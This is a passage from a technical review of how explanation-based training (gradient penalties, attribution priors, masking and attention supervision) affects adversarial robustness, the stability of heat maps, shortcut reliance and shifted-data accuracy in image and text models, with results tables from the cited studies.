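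Gomes's results for the Jacobian penalty, which covers the gradients of all the logits, were much worse. At λ = 1 the network lost about a third of its accuracy on untouched images and scored only 10% under AutoAttack. The little robustness it had was real. It showed none of the signs of masking, since PGD without a size limit broke it completely and the attack that used only outputs was weaker than PGD. Judged by FGSM alone, the ordinary network would wrongly have looked more robust, with 43% accuracy against 18.5% for the penalised one. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on about 200 images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

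The network in the last row of Gomes's table fits the argument about curvature. It came from an earlier defence that penalises curvature, and it kept 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gomes measured the relative error of a linear estimate of the logit. For perturbations of 8/255, the error was similar under the two penalties, at 0.49 for the Jacobian and 0.34 for curvature. At 16/255, it rose to 2.44 for the Jacobian penalty but only 0.45 for the curvature penalty. The Jacobian penalty had made the network nearly linear close to each image but not further out.

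It isn't clear why Finlay and Oberman got 41% at 8/255 and Gomes got 10%. They used different networks and attacks, and they penalised different gradients. The way Finlay and Oberman computed the penalty may also have mattered. To avoid second derivatives, they compared the loss at the image with the loss a short step away along the gradient. That difference depends partly on how the loss curves between the two points, so reducing it also limits curvature.

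### Smooth activations

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) again found different results when it trained a Swin transformer, a large image model, on ImageNet with a gradient penalty. The penalty was the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, the same ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ that appears in the first-order estimate, computed only on natural images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the model kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the leading adversarial training recipe of the time and 0% for ordinary training. At 1/255, the penalised and adversarially trained models were less than half a percentage point apart. On unaltered images, accuracy was 77.8% with the penalty, 77.2% with adversarial training and 84.2% with ordinary training. Training with the penalty took about 63% as long as adversarial training.

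Earlier researchers had used nearly the same formula with poor results on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the activation function. Swin transformers use GELU, which resembles ReLU but has no corner. To isolate the activation function's effect, the team replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or the similar SiLU, briefly retrained each version, and then applied the penalty or adversarial training with the same recipe.

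| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by one or two points with adversarial training. Varga and colleagues had seen no problems from the jumps in a ReLU network's gradients, but their networks were small. At the strength needed for robustness on ImageNet, the penalty ruined the ReLU network's training. Even in smooth networks, accuracy collapsed unless training used both an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a very low learning rate at the start.

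The robustness is unlikely to come from gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the attacks' success by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Images altered to fool the adversarially trained model were less effective against the penalised model than images made with the penalised model's own gradients. The penalised model's accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change grew.

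The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from curvature a short distance from the images. At the images themselves, the two robust models had almost the same average gradient length (0.31, against 28.7 for ordinary training) and similar curvature. In the direction of an attack, the penalised model's gradient and curvature rose faster than the adversarially trained model's. Its training constrained the gradient only at the images, whereas adversarial training also uses points around them.

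Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, offer a different reason for the limits of gradient penalties, based on the density model implicit in a classifier's logits. They argue that ordinary gradient penalties smooth the joint density of an image and a particular label, which can leave the model sensitive to unreliable features tied to other labels. They instead penalise the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which describes how common an image is whatever its label, and report better resistance to attacks. But a shared offset in the logits could bring this penalty to zero without making the network more robust, so the benefit depends on the optimiser finding some other way to lower the penalty.

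### Making gradients follow edges

Robust models have gradient maps that look like the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the edges in the picture. It was −0.45 for ordinary training and +0.56 for both robust models. To test whether image-like gradients also make a model robust, they trained a model only to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the image's edges. This penalty does not limit the size of the gradient. The model still reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the adversarially trained model's score, and 76.8% on unaltered images.

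This is effectively an attribution prior, and its effect on robustness depended on a detail of the formula. Another version aligned edges with the absolute value of the gradient, which is what a heat map usually displays. Training achieved that alignment too, but the model was not robust. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, while its sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next. A developer who looked only at the heat map could have mistaken this model for the robust one.

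### Saliency-guided training

Saliency-guided training trains a model to give the same probabilities after low-gradient features are masked, so it doesn't penalise the gradient directly. In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues tested its robustness to three attacks, FGSM, PGD and a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum. On MNIST, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.25, an ordinarily trained model had 27.9% accuracy under FGSM. Saliency-guided training raised this to 51.8% with a masking setting of 0.3 and 44.3% with a setting of 0.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 points under PGD and about 30 under the momentum attack. On CIFAR-10, it rose by more than 20 points under FGSM with changes of up to 0.025 (about 6/255). They note that an earlier group had found no such benefit.

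All three attacks follow the gradient of the model's own loss. Accuracy under these attacks is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where they fail. The masking penalty is small when the model is almost certain about both versions of an image, and near certainty also shrinks the loss gradient that these attacks rely on. Some or all of the reported gains could therefore be due to gradient masking. AutoAttack, or an attack that uses only the model's outputs, would help settle the question, but the study used neither.

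The comparison with adversarial training is also inconclusive. Under PGD with a limit of 0.2, saliency-guided training scored 49.1% and adversarial training 8.3%. But the adversarial training used only FGSM examples and scored below ordinary training, which reached 16.4%. This resembles the collapse of Gomes's FGSM-trained networks, so it is a poor baseline. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) combines masking with adversarial examples, aiming to learn features that carry over to new data. In the same test by Guesmi and colleagues, this combination scored 49.0%, no better than masking alone. Their own combination, which creates the adversarial example before masking it, reached 55.7%.

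### Stable predictions and stable explanations

Attackers can also alter the input in ways that change the heat map but not the model's answer. How fast the prediction changes with the input depends on the model's gradient. A gradient map shows that gradient, so how fast the map changes depends on the model's curvature.

A model can therefore have stable explanations without stable predictions, or the reverse. The output 100x changes quickly with x, but its gradient is 100 everywhere, so the explanation never changes. A tiny, rapid ripple in the output, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret describe, changes the gradient a lot but the predictions hardly at all.

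*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) penalises the squared distance between the gradient maps of an image and an attacked copy. A stronger penalty made the maps much more stable with little effect on accuracy. Robust Attribution Regularization also limits the change in the loss. According to the summary in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, this method consistently made attributions more stable, and its predictions were about as robust as those of comparable methods and sometimes more so.

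Models with robust predictions often also have readable gradient maps. In a linear model with no constant term, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖. For images of the same length, this distance is larger when x lines up more closely with the gradient w, so a more robust model has a gradient map that looks more like the image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found the same link in neural networks, and it was stronger in networks that were closer to linear.

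Robust training can also make the maps more faithful. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial protein sequences in which they knew which positions determined the label. For one convolutional network, the positions with the largest input gradients matched the true ones with a precision of 0.41 after ordinary training and 0.99 after adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs during training gave 0.81, while weight decay (0.45) and dropout (0.39), which switches off random units, made little difference. Training with a little Gaussian noise is roughly equivalent to penalising the squared length of the input gradient. Gradient penalties might therefore help too, but the experiment did not include them.

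### The learning rate changes the explanation

The stability of gradient maps also depends on the learning rate, a setting unrelated to explanations that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with different learning rates, then searched for small input changes that altered the direction of each gradient map as much as possible while keeping the log-probabilities nearly the same. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the original and altered maps after scaling both to length one, so it is 0 for maps with the same direction and 2 for opposite ones.

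For a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.10, or from about 36 degrees to 6 as an angle. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. An explicit gradient penalty at the lower learning rate did about as well, with a score of 0.11 and 84% accuracy, but training took roughly four times as long. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function after training lowered the score to 0.00, which means perfectly stable explanations, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

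Their first proposition explains the learning-rate effect by comparing the same network trained by stochastic gradient descent at two constant learning rates. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that training has nearly converged to a stable state. It also assumes that a ratio comparing the strength of the signals in the layers with their sensitivity to the input and the size of the weights does not fall as the learning rate rises. Under these assumptions, the network trained at the larger rate has, on average, a greatest curvature with respect to the input that is approximately no higher than the other network's.

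Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the loss curves gently enough as the weights change, because where it curves more sharply, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further up the opposite side. For a squared-error loss, the total curvature can be at most 2/η, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 at 0.5. A known inequality then converts this limit on curvature in the weights into one on curvature in the input. The inequality includes the ratio, so the argument needs the third assumption. Without that assumption, the conversion could fail, since the one-pixel network's sharpness changed when its outputs did not.

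Mehrpanah and colleagues present the result as a trend across training runs that may not hold for every pair of runs, and it doesn't cover optimisers with adaptive step sizes. The evidence is also weaker on CIFAR-10, where the higher learning rate lowered a ResNet-18's score from 0.35 to 0.24 for plain gradients but raised it from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLift, another attribution method. The explicit gradient penalty made plain gradients less stable, raising their score to 0.57. A comparison model trained without the penalty should therefore have the same learning rate as the penalised model. Otherwise, a difference in the stability of their explanations may come from the learning rate rather than the penalty.

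### The entropy limit on attention maps

The gain often doesn't extend to attention maps. The table gives sensitivity scores for an image transformer trained on Imagenette. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers into one map. The last column is the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it falls on a few image patches. The maximum here is 5.27.

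| Training | Gradient map | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| High learning rate | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 5.03 |
| Adversarial training | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.27 |

The gradient penalty made the gradient map steadier but both attention maps less steady. A developer who measured only the gradient map would have missed the effect on the attention maps.

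According to the second proposition of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the higher the minimum entropy of an attention layer, the less an attack can change its attention weights. If the minimum equals the entropy of even attention, the weights can't change at all. With two patches and no minimum, an attack could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the minimum entropy keeps both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible move is 0.28.

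A higher learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices that produce queries and keys, which lets softmax concentrate attention on fewer patches and so lowers the minimum. Although a higher learning rate makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input, it allows the attention maps to change more. It also makes the maps more sharply focused, which many people would consider a better explanation. Raising the softmax temperature would instead make the maps steadier but too diffuse to be informative.

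The proof limits how far the attention weights could move, but doesn't show that an attack can move them that far in a given network. Average entropy can't account for the large differences in sensitivity on CIFAR-10. It was within 0.0001 of its maximum for every training method, while sensitivity scores for last-layer attention ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The higher learning rate lowered the last-layer score from 0.91 to 0.00 and slightly raised the score for rollout.

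To test whether softmax was the obstacle, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. On Imagenette, the higher learning rate then lowered sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.33 for last-layer attention and from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout. This happened only when the attention layer used the GELU function, and even the lowered scores were above those of the ordinary softmax model, so the maps were still less stable than with softmax.

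## Reliance on shortcuts and performance on shifted data

Training can move a heat map onto the right part of an image while the model's answers still depend on the wrong part. Researchers can't tell from more heat maps whether this has changed, so they have to remove the shortcut or break its link to the label, and then measure accuracy again.

### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues ran such a test on images they had built. They pasted items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained models to name the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a particular type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. It matched just as often in one test set and was assigned at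 random in the other.

They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a pretrained image transformer. Each training run added one of four losses, all of which used the outline of the clothing as a mask:

- *Invariance* penalises the share of the input gradient that falls outside the clothing.
- *Alignment* penalises the angle between the gradient map and the mask.
- *Sufficiency* trains the model to classify a copy of the image that shows only the clothing.
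- *Uncertainty* trains the model to give all ten classes equal probability when the clothing is covered.

Invariance and alignment are attribution priors. Sufficiency and uncertainty never compute an explanation and use the mask only to alter the training images.

The attribution priors raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on masked images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Most of this gain came from sufficiency on images with the corner square or with backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time. Sufficiency helped less with the colour cast, which masking doesn't remove because it also tints the clothing. Uncertainty rarely helped. The image transformer followed the same pattern, but had less room to improve because it was more accurate to begin with.

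A map can improve more than behaviour partly because invariance and alignment depend only on proportions. Suppose the gradient totals 4 on the clothing and 4 on the corner square, so the clothing has a 50% share. If training raises the clothing's total to 12, its share rises to 75%, but the square still affects the output as much as before.

The improvement in the maps also depended on how the researchers drew them. The penalties used plain input gradients, and the improvement carried over to two related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for three methods that cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

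### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each model on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut. Their foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

Φ = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the shortcut

Suppose a model scores 60% on images showing only the clothing and 90% on images showing only the corner square. Its foreground preference, Φ, is the difference, −30 points. If training changes the scores to 70% and 50%, Φ becomes +20. The two accuracies also matter separately, because Φ rises even when a model only gets worse at using the shortcut. Uncertainty often raised Φ while lowering accuracy on both kinds of image.

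The ordinary ResNet18 did better on the corner square than on the clothing at all three strengths, even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images. It relied more on backgrounds and colour casts than on the clothing only when these matched the class very often. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, while the attribution priors had smaller and less consistent effects.

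Faithfulness followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. To measure it, the team removed pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with those the map scored highest and once with those it scored lowest. With a faithful map, the model should lose its original prediction quickly in the first case and keep it for longer in the second. The score adds up the difference over n steps:

score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

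Lᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original prediction after i steps of removing low-scoring pixels, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way for removing high-scoring pixels. The cube gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the eleventh has an eighth of the weight of the first.

When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. The attribution priors raised the score in some cases, mainly for gradient maps. When the corner square matched the class 95% of the time, all four losses together improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the faithfulness score still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the map had moved further towards the clothing than the model's behaviour had. The original map could be highly faithful because it highlighted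 the square that the model was using, so a high faithfulness score doesn't mean that the model uses the intended evidence.

The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. According to the paper's main text, the team chose λ by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, though an appendix states that they used validation data.

### Better maps and better diagnoses in chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already found a similar gap in hospital images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They trained a ResNet-18 to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. When the task was detecting pneumonia, the misleading cue was instead whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back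 to front.

The table gives results on the reversed test data, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the input gradient matches the region people marked as relevant.

| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
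| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| "Right for the right reasons" loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the marked region. Activation matching penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside that region shuffled.

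On the heart task, both methods improved the maps and the AUC. On pneumonia, activation matching gave the best AUC but slightly less overlap than ordinary training. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its AUC rose only from 0.20 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. It may have stopped the network from following the misleading cue without teaching it to recognise pneumonia. Shuffling gave the best AUC on the heart task, though its maps were no better than with ordinary training.

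On data with no misleading cue, where the collection was unrelated to the diagnosis, activation matching lowered the heart AUC from 0.93 to 0.63. GradMask made almost no difference on this data.

Viviano and colleagues point out that a mask can't remove a misleading feature inside the region it marks. Differences between scanners, for instance, could affect the whole X-ray, like the colour cast in the clothing images. A network can also learn a pattern inside the marked region and respond to similar patterns outside it. Their datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so they don't conclude that maps and generalisation are always unrelated. In their simplest test, where the network had to count crosses while ignoring a box in the corner, maps and accuracy improved together.

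### Accuracy gains from irrelevant regions

Even when accuracy on shifted data rises, the explanations may not be the cause. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Models for this task often guess from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most "what colour" questions in the training data is "white", a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing because the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

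HINT and SCR both train the model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT ranks regions by the gradient of the correct answer and penalises departures from people's ranking. SCR penalises the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Each method had raised test accuracy by eight to ten points, which researchers attributed to better use of the image.

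Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed people's scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In others, they assigned scores at random. The baseline accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions treated as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people chose | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
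| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

In statistical tests, the versions of each method did not differ significantly from one another, but every version differed clearly from the baseline. The versions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong. HINT with the right regions matched its variants on about 90% to 92% of test questions, but matched the baseline on only 84%.

The extra losses seem to have removed what the models had learned about which answers were common, which helps only when those answers change between training and testing. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% for the baseline to between 70% and 76%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, test accuracy also fell, from 64.4% to between 59% and 62%.

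To test this idea, Shrestha and colleagues added a loss that uses no regions. It pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CPv2, about the same as with the two explanation methods.

Training with the correct regions improved the explanations somewhat, since the region that most influenced the model's answer was more often among the three most relevant ones. But this was true for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and accuracy was no higher.

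Anything that makes a model less likely to guess common answers raises its score on VQA-CPv2, so the result may not hold for other tasks. In Stacey and colleagues' text experiments, for example, shuffled targets made the model worse.

### Why a penalty at each example can miss a shortcut

A gradient penalty acts only at the training examples, so it can miss a shortcut whose effect builds up between them. Suppose every training image either has a coloured patch (s = 1) or doesn't (s = 0), and the network's output depends on it as

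f(s) = 3s² − 2s³

The slope is 6s − 6s², which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1. A penalty on the slope at the training images is therefore zero, even though adding the patch raises the output from 0 to 1. The slope reaches 1.5 halfway between the two values, where there are no training images. Requiring a slope below 1 everywhere would rule out this function, but a general limit on slopes also restricts how the network can use legitimate features.

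*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument for Gaussian processes, models in which a length scale sets how quickly the output can vary with each feature. For a case with two features, one of them irrelevant, the paper requires the slope along the irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point and derives a lower bound on how much the output can still change with that feature. The bound becomes small only when the expected value of 1/(length scale)² is small, which means the functions must be very smooth. Developers of neural networks usually can't set smoothness separately for each feature, so they have to smooth the whole model.

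A small neural network behaved as expected from the argument. With a gradient penalty but no weight decay, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature at the training points but bent between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Varga and colleagues had looked for this staircase problem in a network with a single input and not found it, but it can appear with only two inputs.

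The alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and still require the right answer. Heo and colleagues search within a set limit for the change that most increases the loss, as in adversarial training but only inside the mask. They prove that the irrelevant feature's remaining effect is then at most proportional to the greatest distance, along that feature, from any possible input to the nearest one that the trained model handles well. If training covers every possible value of the feature, this distance is zero and so is the effect, without any extra smoothing.

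Covering every value is hard when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained with random noise on the irrelevant features. Each of D irrelevant features equals the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). When K = 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90.

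They therefore also combined the perturbations with a gradient penalty. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images, in percent.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

All three tests check the model's behaviour as well as its explanation maps. The digit test uses a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and indicates a random wrong digit during testing. The leaf test replaces the background with a single average colour. This favours training on altered backgrounds, so the test design explains part of the perturbation method's lead there. The skin lesion test groups images by whether they contain a coloured patch, which appears only beside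 harmless lesions.

The digits also show the smoothing directly, since the gradient penalty shrank the gradients on both the decoy half and the digit half. With the penalty, the median gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With a related perturbation method, the gradient on the decoy was far larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit.

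On the skin images, the gradient penalty made the network rely less on the patch but miss more cancers, which the worst-group score does not show. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.1% on harmless lesions without a patch, but fell from 79.6% to 63.2% on cancerous lesions. The combined method reached 69.6% and 70.4% on the same two groups.

### Evidence that explanation penalties can change reliance

Gradient penalties still do better than ordinary training in the results of Heo and colleagues, as they do in the earliest experiments. The test images in Decoy MNIST break the link between the grey swatch and the digit, and this intervention makes test accuracy a measure of how much a model relies on the swatch. Ross and colleagues report that penalising gradients at the swatch overcame this reliance.

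They found the same with tabular data. They joined measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test data. Penalising the gradients of those four features prevented the drop. In both cases they had planted the shortcut and could mark it exactly.

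In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ordinary photographs to place a larger share of their positive attribution inside rough boxes drawn around the objects. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, boxes on 25 images raised that share by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. These experiments show a change only in the attribution maps. In general, better maps tended to come with lower accuracy. The researchers think this is partly because the networks lose background clues that also help on the test photographs.

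The test of reliance used Waterbirds-100, where every landbird in the training data appears on land and every waterbird on water. The test data include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 guided by boxes on 1% of the training images.

| Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
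| Last convolutional layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
| Input pixels | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |

Guiding the coarse attribution map at the last convolutional layer clearly reduced reliance on the background but didn't remove it, since random guessing would score 50% on either unfamiliar combination of bird and background. Guiding the attribution at the input pixels slightly improved accuracy on landbirds and reduced it on waterbirds. When Rao and colleagues instead trained the network to identify the background and ignore the bird, guidance at the input lowered overall accuracy from 78.1% to 75.1%. The same kind of penalty can therefore help or hurt depending on the layer it is applied to.

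Recent methods replace the gradient with other attributions. Chen and colleagues search for a small set of image regions that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. If the most important region lies outside the object, training lowers the model's confidence when only that region is visible. This method is closer to training on masked images than a gradient penalty is.

Their method raised a ResNet-101's accuracy on Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs with object masks, from 41.2% to 55.9%. But a control that used the same masks only to remove backgrounds at random reached 56.3%, so the gain didn't require the attribution loss. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method averaged 68.6%, and two such controls averaged 67.6% and 67.4%. The method beat both controls in three of the six. The attribution maps also improved under most attribution methods not used in training.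 None of these tests removed a shortcut or changed its link to the label.

They also trained an agent that operates a phone by clicking on the screen. It succeeded on 89.2% of its test tasks, compared with 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages correspond to 58 and 55 successes out of 65, so the gain may be three clicks in a single training run. Rewarding successful clicks without an attribution loss raised success to 87.7%, but the overlap between the attribution and the correct button fell.

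In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a second network instead of human masks to learn which regions make the classifier most confident in the correct class. The classifier then learned to match its heat maps to those regions. The researchers trained on one of four photograph collections at a time and tested on the other three. Their method was the most accurate of the five compared in 8 of the 12 pairings, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. Averaged over all 12, it was about 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training.

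This tests behaviour on shifted data, but the collections differ in many ways, so it can't show which evidence the classifier stopped using. The learned masks also share a weakness with saliency-guided training. If a watermark makes the classifier confident, training encourages the second network to include it in the mask, and the penalty then directs the heat map towards the watermark.

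## Attention supervision and the layers it does not reach

Dembinsky and colleagues found that image classifiers can learn to produce better heat maps without much change in the evidence they use. One possible cause of this in text transformers is that attention supervision usually acts on a single layer near the top, after the lower layers have already moved information between words.

### What a top-layer weight measures

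Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this movement in BERT, which has 12 layers. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position was to each input word, as a share of its total sensitivity to all the words. The median share for the word at that position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different word had the largest share at about 30% of positions.

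Suppose people mark "charming" as the rationale in the review "A charming film by Spielberg", and the name happens to predict praise in the training data. The first layer could copy information about the name into the position of "charming", and the top layer could then put all its attention on that position. The top-layer attention would match the rationale perfectly, but the classifier would still receive information about the name. Supervision does train the lower layers somewhat, because their output determines the top layer's queries and keys, but the penalty doesn't measure which words those layers mix.

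Even within one layer, different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three words have the values 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. If people marked the second word, training could raise its weight from 0.10 to 0.80 without changing the layer's output. Brunner and colleagues prove that different weights with the same output generally exist when the number of tokens exceeds the dimension of the value vectors by at least two. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so this matters mostly for long texts.

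### Local and whole-model attributions

Top-layer attention is a local attribution, since it describes one layer. A whole-model attribution follows information from the input words to the output.

Attention rollout is one example. Each layer adds a position's old vector to the new mix, so rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results across layers. Suppose the model in the Spielberg example has two layers. In the first, the position of "charming" attends only to "Spielberg", and the special token at the start attends only to itself. In the second, the special token attends only to "charming". Top-layer attention gives "charming" a score of 1 and "Spielberg" 0. Rollout gives each of them 0.25, and the other 0.5 stays with the special token.

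Rollout still leaves out much of the computation. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that attention is only one part of a layer and that the other parts can strongly affect how information mixes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) presents ALTI, a method that includes the whole attention block with its value vectors. DecompX, a later method, adds the feed-forward networks between attention blocks and can include the final classifier. Another way to account for the omitted computation is input times gradient, which multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value.

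### The joint and the constrained objective

Ferreira and colleagues compared these attributions in sentiment classifiers. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer that accepts long texts, on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. People had rated the sentiment of each phrase in these sentences, and a simple rule turned the ratings into rationales. The researchers guided the model with top-layer attention, rollout or input times gradient, and reserved ALTI and two versions of DecompX to check the results. They report 15 runs with different random seeds for each kind of training.

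The joint objective is the usual one, and the best λ was 1 for all three guided attributions. The constrained objective instead minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a limit b. Its usual form is

classification loss + μ × (explanation loss − b)

The weight μ changes during training, rising while the explanation loss is above the limit b and falling once the loss is below it. To choose b, Ferreira and colleagues first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go.

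The table gives plausibility scores on held-out film-review sentences. The score is the chance, in percent, that an attribution ranks a random marked token above a random unmarked one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The last column uses the version of DecompX that includes the classifier.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
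| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

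With the joint objective, supervising top-layer attention raised its plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6. Of the non-guided attributions, only ALTI changed noticeably, by about twice its standard deviation between seeds. Ferreira and colleagues also scored each layer separately and found that plausibility had risen only in the top layer. They then compared how supervised and ordinary models ranked the words of the same text. The rankings agreed about as well as those of two ordinary models with different seeds, except under top-layer attention.

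Joint training with the whole-model attributions barely improved even the guided attribution. For rollout, the explanation loss could go as low as 0.032, but joint training left it at 0.064. A larger λ reduced it to the minimum but raised the classification loss. This trade-off was milder with top-layer attention.

The constrained objective changed this when rollout was the guided attribution. Every other attribution also became more plausible, as did the lower layers. Constraining top-layer attention still left the plausibility of most other attributions unchanged.

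### The cost of forcing the match

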